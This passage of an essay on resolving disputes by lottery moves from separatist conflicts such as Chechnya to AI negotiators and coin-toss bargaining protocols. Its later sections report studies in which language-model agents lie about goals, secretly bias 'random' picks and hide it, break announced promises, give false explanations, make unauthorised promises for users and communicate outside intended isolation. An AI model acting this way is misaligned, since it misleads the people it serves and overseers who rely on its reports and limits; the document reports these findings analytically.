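A draw does not necessarily reveal more weakness than a negotiated deal. A government that accepts a 20% chance of losing a region worth 10 shows that it would rather lose 2, on average, than fight. A government that gives up 4 by granting autonomy shows that it would rather lose 4 than fight. If observers reason this way, the autonomy deal makes the government look weaker. They should also learn nothing more about its resolve from the result of the draw, since that depends on chance.

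Other separatists may draw a different lesson, however. Autonomy for Tatarstan left Russia's borders intact, whereas a lottery over Chechnya would have shown that the government was prepared to let a republic go. That might matter more to them than the odds of winning.

A government that negotiates a concession can also justify it with a reason that applies to nobody else. Some of Mikhail Gorbachev's critics thought he could have let the Baltic states leave the Soviet Union because it had annexed them by force, a claim that no other union republic could make. Toft notes that such a distinction can keep a concession from becoming a precedent. A lottery provides no reason why one region won, so neighbouring regions can more easily ask for the same chance. Nobody seems to have tested whether observers see lotteries this way.

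### Entry fees and one-time draws

Charging a fee to enter the draw would discourage casual claims. Suppose that nine regions value independence at 10 and the tenth values it at 50. A 20% chance is worth 2 to each of the nine and 10 to the tenth, so only the tenth would pay a fee between 2 and 10. With one claimant instead of ten, the government's expected loss falls from 20 to 2. Instead of paying a fee, a region might have to win a two-thirds majority in a referendum, or agree to lose some of its autonomy if it lost the draw.

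The fee must also be smaller than what the region would lose in a war. Otherwise, the region would do better to fight, since war offers the same odds. Students who had to pay for a coin flip usually fought instead.

A government could instead announce that it will only ever hold one draw. The other regions would have little reason to believe this, because if the government preferred a draw to a war with the first region, it would probably prefer a draw to a war with the second. A constitutional ban on further draws might help, but the government would have had to change the constitution to hold the first draw and could change it again.

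A single draw for all the regions would limit the loss more reliably. The government could offer a 20% chance that one region leaves, with the winner picked at random from those that enter. Its expected loss would be 2 no matter how many regions entered. But if all ten entered, each would have only a 2% chance of leaving, and a region with a 20% chance of leaving through war might well prefer to fight.

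The Chechens would have had little reason to accept any of these offers. They governed Chechnya themselves before each Russian invasion, so a draw with a 20% chance of independence would have meant an 80% chance of losing what they already had. In August 1994 Dudayev offered to resign as president in return for recognition of Chechnya's independence.

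## AI negotiators: programmed coin tosses and language models

Two computer programs can have incompatible goals, just as two states can, but programs have no voters, and their designers can decide in advance how they will behave in a dispute. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, designed a procedure in which such programs toss a coin. The loser accepts the result because its designer programmed it to keep agreements.

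### A coin toss over coloured blocks

Their examples take place in a toy world where agents move coloured blocks between numbered slots. An agent's goal is any arrangement of the blocks that would satisfy the agent. The goal's worth is the most work the agent would do to achieve it, and picking up or putting down a block takes one unit of work. An agent's utility is the worth of its goal, if achieved, minus the work it has done.

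Two agents can often find a plan that satisfies both, so they only have to bargain over who does which part. But one agent may want the white block on top of the black one in slot 2, while the other wants the black block on top of the white one in slot 1. No arrangement satisfies both, so they negotiate over how to weight a coin. The winner of the toss achieves its goal and the loser gets nothing. If they cannot agree on a weighting, the blocks stay where they are.

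The procedure chooses the weighting that maximises the product of the two agents' utilities. This rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1950 that it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions for a fair bargain. One condition is that neither side does worse than it would without a deal, and another is that two sides in identical positions gain equally.

Suppose that A would gain g(A) from winning the toss, after subtracting its work, and B would gain g(B). If A wins with probability p, the product of what they can expect is

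p · g(A) × (1 − p) · g(B) = p(1 − p) × g(A) · g(B).

The coin cannot change g(A) or g(B), so the procedure only has to maximize p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. An agent that would gain 100 from winning therefore gets the same odds as one that would gain 1. Neither has a reason to exaggerate how much it would gain, but the result is wasteful because the two would gain more in total if the first agent won outright.

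The odds are even because neither agent gets anything if the talks fail. The two states disputing the island could go to war instead, which is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, so the same rule would multiply their gains over war:

(100p − 48) × (68 − 100p).

Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which is largest halfway between 48% and 68%. A would get a 58% chance of winning the lottery, close to its 60% chance of winning the war. The rule therefore gives equal odds to agents that cannot harm each other, and nearly Powell's odds to states that can.

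Zlotkin and Rosenschein note an exception when the blocks already stand the way one agent wants. That agent will let the talks fail, because failure leaves the blocks where they are. The possessor therefore has an advantage even without armies.

The agents can also work together although only one of them will win. In one example, each wants the same block moved to a different slot, and both want another pair of blocks swapped. Each agent's goal is worth 10 to it and would take 10 units of work to achieve alone, so a toss at the start would be worth nothing to either. If they first swap the pair together, doing 2 units of work each, and then toss, the winner needs only 2 more units to finish, and each can expect ½(10 − 2) − 2 = 2. In another example, the agents toss first and the loser then helps the winner, which raises what each can expect from 1 to 3. That loser has to work for a goal it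 does not share, whereas a state that lost a draw for an island would only have to leave the island alone.

### What the design assumes

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume conditions that remove much of what has kept states from settling disputes by lottery. Designers build their agents to keep public commitments, which others can monitor and, if necessary, enforce. Each negotiation is separate, so conceding in one cannot encourage the next challenger. The agents also maximise expected utility, so they prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50, whereas a cautious government would take the $50.

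An agent can gain by lying about its goal. Suppose one of the agents with the pair of blocks to swap pretends to have an easier goal. Winning then seems worth less to it, so the two agree on a coin that gives the liar a 4/7 chance of winning, which makes their expected gains look equal. The liar's real expected gain rises from 2 to about 2.6, and the honest agent's falls to about 1.4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a procedure that rewards honesty when agents conceal only how much they value their goals, but none for agents that conceal the goals themselves.

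### How a language model could come to avoid chance

The AI agents that now answer messages and arrange meetings for people run on language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of human writing and then, usually, from people's ratings of their answers. Nobody needs to write a rule about coin tosses into them for them to acquire an aversion to chance. It could happen in three ways:

- Human writing and human ratings may teach the model that serious decisions call for reasons.
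- The agent's principal may instruct it never to stake something on a draw.
- The principal may have to approve the result, so that an agent willing to gamble still cannot hand over what it loses.

Training could even exaggerate people's aversion to coin tosses. Only 17% of Keren and Teigen's students would toss a coin to decide who got the intensive-care bed. If people like them rated a model's answers, about five in six would prefer an answer that picked a patient to one that recommended a coin toss. A model that learned to give the answer most raters preferred would then pick a patient every time.

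In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and language models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, and allowed "flip a coin" as an answer. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models chose the coin much less often than people did, and most of them hardly ever chose it. Rewording the option, for example to say that the patients were too similar, made little difference to most models.

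The models may have rarely chosen the coin because their answers varied less than people's, not because of a specific aversion to coins. In a version without the coin, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, but no model departed from its own usual answer more than about 6% of the time. A system that nearly always gives its most likely answer will rarely give one that only a minority of people choose. Claude 3.5 Haiku varied its answers most and also chose the coin most often, which fits this explanation.

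Training easily changed this reluctance. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen the coin. None of the four had used the coin before training, and they used it often afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had not wanted one, and they failed to flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

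A model may also avoid a coin toss because it is trying to do the most good. According to *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models put total benefit ahead of fairness when they allocated indivisible goods, unless told to be fair. Such a model would give the prize to whoever gained most from it instead of using Zlotkin and Rosenschein's coin toss.

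### Two coin tosses in a simulated office

No published experiment seems to have offered language models a lottery as an alternative to war. The nearest evidence on whether they propose, accept and obey a draw comes from an experiment set in an imaginary company. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had AI agents assign four employees to two projects by 10 o'clock. Either Alice or Carol had to work with Bob, and both had privately refused because of his harassment and sexist comments. Their agents read about this in their messages and had instructions to keep it confidential. Usually both agents claimed the project without Bob and neither gave way. In the main version, only 16 of 70 runs with open-weight models (which anyone can download) filled both projects.

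In 11 of 80 runs with a stricter confidentiality rule, an agent mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots. Most of the proposals came from the agent of Dan, the fourth employee, which chaired the discussion. The others usually refused. A toss took place in only two runs, and Carol's agent lost both times:

- With DeepSeek V4 Pro, her claim stayed on the project she wanted, and the project with Bob went unfilled.
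- With Kimi K3, her agent had promised in front of the others to obey the coin, and it moved her to the project with Bob.

Taraz and colleagues present these cases as anecdotes, and two tosses are far too few to estimate how often models obey.

In another run with Kimi K3, Carol's agent rejected a coin flip, telling the group it would be "a do-over of a closed call". In its private reasoning, the agent objected instead that the flip meant a 50% chance of working with Bob. In a version with no confidentiality rule, an agent revealed its employee's objection to a colleague instead of accepting a coin flip, because it judged the disclosure less harmful.

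These agents were avoiding a bad result and may not have disliked chance itself. They also had little to lose by refusing, because nothing in the simulation forced anyone to work with Bob. If the preferred project is worth 100 to an agent and working with Bob is worth 0, the agent should refuse a fair coin toss whenever it values deadlock at more than 50. Whoever holds the island reasons the same way when they doubt that refusing will lead to war.

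A simulated crisis between states gives little more reason to expect AI negotiators to settle disputes by lottery. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. A leader who never gives way might still accept a lottery because it might win, but would have to give way completely if it lost.

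### Who holds the coin

When a language model announces the result of a toss, it may not have tossed anything. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 42 every time when asked to pick a number at random without first reasoning about it. (LLM stands for large language model.)

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences also influence choices that are supposed to be random. Models first rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a separate conversation, a group of friends who could not agree on their weekend plans asked the model to pick one of two activities "completely at random". The ratings predicted the picks, which would not have happened if the picks had been random.

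| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correlation between its ratings and its picks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 |
| A clock precise to a millionth of a second | 0.53 |
| A coin-flip tool | 0.14 |

The model could have used the clock to choose fairly, but it often checked the time before deciding which option each result would select. Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated climbing a mountain far above going to a nightclub, did the same. In one run it took an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and chose the mountain again. The models seldom disclosed this. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they could reason for as long as possible.

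Two negotiating agents should agree on what heads and tails mean before the toss, and neither should generate the result itself. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) suggests that capable models can use an outside source of chance. In repeated games, stronger models followed the random numbers they received when given a hint to do so, while weaker ones remained predictable.

If the agents share no trusted coin, they can use a method that the computer scientist Manuel Blum described in 1981. One agent picks heads or tails and sends the other an encrypted version of the pick, which the sender cannot later change. The other agent guesses, and the first then reveals its pick. This prevents the trick with the clock, but the agent that made the pick learns the result first and can refuse to reveal the pick if it has lost.

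### Keeping a promise to lose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games where players announce a move and then choose one in private. In one game, diners who will split the bill equally announce whether they will order a cheap or an expensive meal. On average, the models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of cases, and most of their reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

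The rate of broken promises in these games probably overstates how often a model would disobey a coin toss it had agreed to. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Each game was also played only once, with no punishment for breaking a promise. But the loser of a single draw for an island would be in much the same position once its army was free to attack.

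Repeated interaction seems to help language models keep promises, as it helped the students who tossed coins with the same partner for 30 rounds. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), agents with separate programming tasks had to share one computer. They bid for time on it with limited credits and could bargain in private. Some agreed to take turns, and some kept earlier deals even when they would have gained by breaking them. One agent's reasoning included the words "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Such arrangements appeared mainly with newer models, and only when the agents could remember earlier tasks.

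### Blame and ratification

An AI agent acting for itself would have its own goals and no human to consult. Something close to this has already happened at OpenAI. Kumar and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software into a message board. The agents invented rules, such as HOLD and VETO, for managing what they shared.

An agent of this kind faces no elections or public anger. Its developer might replace it after a serious loss. But unlike voters who have just lost a province and have only that result to judge, a developer who sees thousands of the agent's negotiations can judge it by its average result.

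A government that sends an AI agent to negotiate still has to face those voters. It might escape some blame by saying the agent agreed to the draw, just as players in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment escaped some blame by handing over the decision. Its opponents could also accuse it of letting a machine gamble with the country's land. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

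An agent that negotiates for people still needs them to ratify its deals, unlike one that acts for itself. In one of the office simulations, Carol's agent won the project she wanted by promising Alice a place at meetings that Carol did not attend. The agent told Carol afterwards that she could "ratify or claw back" the offer. Across nine models, 31 of 180 agents promised favours on an employee's behalf, and no employee had authorised these promises.

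Such an agent would be a poor partner in a lottery. Suppose that agents for A and B agree on a 60 to 40 draw for the island. B will certainly obey the result, and A's government will accept a loss with probability r. If B wins the draw, it gets either an island worth 100 or a war worth 32. The draw is therefore worth

0.4 × (100r + 32(1 − r)) = 12.8 + 27.2r

to B. Fighting at once is worth 32, so B should agree only if it is at least 71% sure that A's government will accept a loss. Faster or more skilful bargaining between the agents does not lower that figure.

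A government could commit itself in advance by giving its agent full authority, as the employees in the office simulation did when they told their agents not to wait for approval. An employee can probably accept a week on the wrong project, but a government that lost an island this way would have a strong reason to claim that its agent had exceeded its instructions.

### Values and reasons at second hand

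A delegate can treat something as beyond price because its principal does. Taraz and colleagues varied the reason why Alice avoided Bob while leaving Carol's reason unchanged. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, produced these results:

| Alice's reason for avoiding Bob | Did she threaten to quit? | Runs in which she ended up working with him |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Yes | 0 of 8 |
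| His laugh and other mannerisms | No | 6 of 8 |
| His French accent | No | 6 of 8 |
| His French accent, with much stronger feelings | Yes | 6 of 8 |

When the reason was harassment, Alice's agent never gave up its claim, and in one run it reasoned that her refusal was "not negotiable". When she threatened to quit over an accent, the agent questioned whether her reason was legitimate in every run and gave way in most. Alice's friends had also told her in their messages that the accent was a bad reason, so the agent may have been following their opinion. Each version was run only eight times, so the result is only suggestive.

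If it holds more widely, an AI agent would adopt some of its principal's sacred values and drop others without saying so. A government that regarded a holy place as non-negotiable might find that its agent had treated the claim as a prejudice. It would then probably choose another agent or write stricter instructions, but instructions do not always work. A strong confidentiality rule cut the share of agents that revealed the employee's objection to Bob from 71% to 1%, but telling agents never to lie did not reduce false claims.

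An AI agent acting for itself would have sacred values only if its training had given it some. Two agents trained differently might have no sacred values in common, and they might see nothing unusual in a lottery that both their makers would find offensive.

Two programs can accept a coin toss without an explanation, but a minister who uses one of the programs has to explain the result to other people. Language models might make this problem worse because they can produce reasons so easily. Of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob in the main version of the office simulation, 107 gave false or misleading explanations. Negotiators who want the extra report that Elster complained about can now get it in a minute, and so can their opponents.

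### What any strategic agent would face

AI negotiators can also dispute the odds of a lottery. An agent that expects the coin to be weighted by its strength or needs has a motive to misrepresent them, as the agent that got a 4/7 chance did. Taraz and colleagues found that in 60 of 82 simulations, at least one language model agent believed or suspected that another was being untruthful. Unlike generals, two software agents could give their secret information to a program that calculates the odds, reports only those and then deletes everything else. The program would still need a way to check that the information was true.

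The loser's incentive to refuse is just as general. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could rule out refusal by design, but a language model is less certain to comply. In the same version of the office simulation, Kimi K3 accepted and obeyed a coin toss in one run and refused one in another, so knowing which model an opponent used would not have been enough to predict what it would do.

Like possession, which mattered even among the coloured blocks, reputation can matter without voters. It may matter more to an AI agent than to a government, because thousands of copies of the same model can be negotiating at once. If one copy accepts a coin toss over a doubtful claim, its opponents learn something about all the others. If a shop's agent settles every disputed $100 refund with a fair coin, a customer with no valid complaint can gain $50 on average by inventing one. The shop would be encouraging claims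 from anyone with an internet connection, a far larger group than the twenty or so republics Russia feared encouraging.

War's advantages over a lottery depend on an AI agent's goals. A ruler may fight to stay in office for another 18 months, and an agent acting for that ruler would have the same motive. An agent with no office to keep would lack that motive, but it might still value holding the disputed prize during the fighting.

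### Small disputes and islands

AI agents could use lotteries more than people do because they can be indifferent to risk. Italy and the Netherlands had good reason to prefer a year each on the Security Council to a coin toss for two, but an agent that maximises its expected result would value both options equally, and would choose the coin toss if splitting the term reduced its total value even slightly. Repetition would also make the gamble easier for the agent's principal to accept. A company whose agent settled 1,000 equal disputes a year by coin toss would win between about 470 and 530 of them in 19 years out of 20.

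Chance is also useful to identical agents, because copies of one model with the same information tend to choose the same action and can block each other indefinitely. *DPBench* (2026) tests five models on a problem of this kind, and one version of its instructions has the agents wait a turn or two at random before taking a shared resource.

Many of these disputes would take place on a platform that could enforce the result. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents meeting on the open internet have no common rules for resolving conflicts, whereas a platform can set rules and punish those who break them. A platform could hold the disputed computing time, toss the coin and give the time to the winner without needing the loser to cooperate.

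AI agents may not use lotteries often, because they may also be better than people at finding alternatives. The agents sharing a computer, for example, had credits to bid with. Two agents that can compare thousands of package deals in an afternoon should also find more trades like the Beagle Channel settlement, which separated the islands from the sea around them, so agents with the most to trade would need lotteries least.

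Both arguments could be right about different disputes. Coin tosses between AI agents seem most likely where the stakes are small, the same parties meet again and a platform controls the prize. A dispute over an island has none of these features, and the government would still have an army that could overturn the result, no matter who negotiated the draw.
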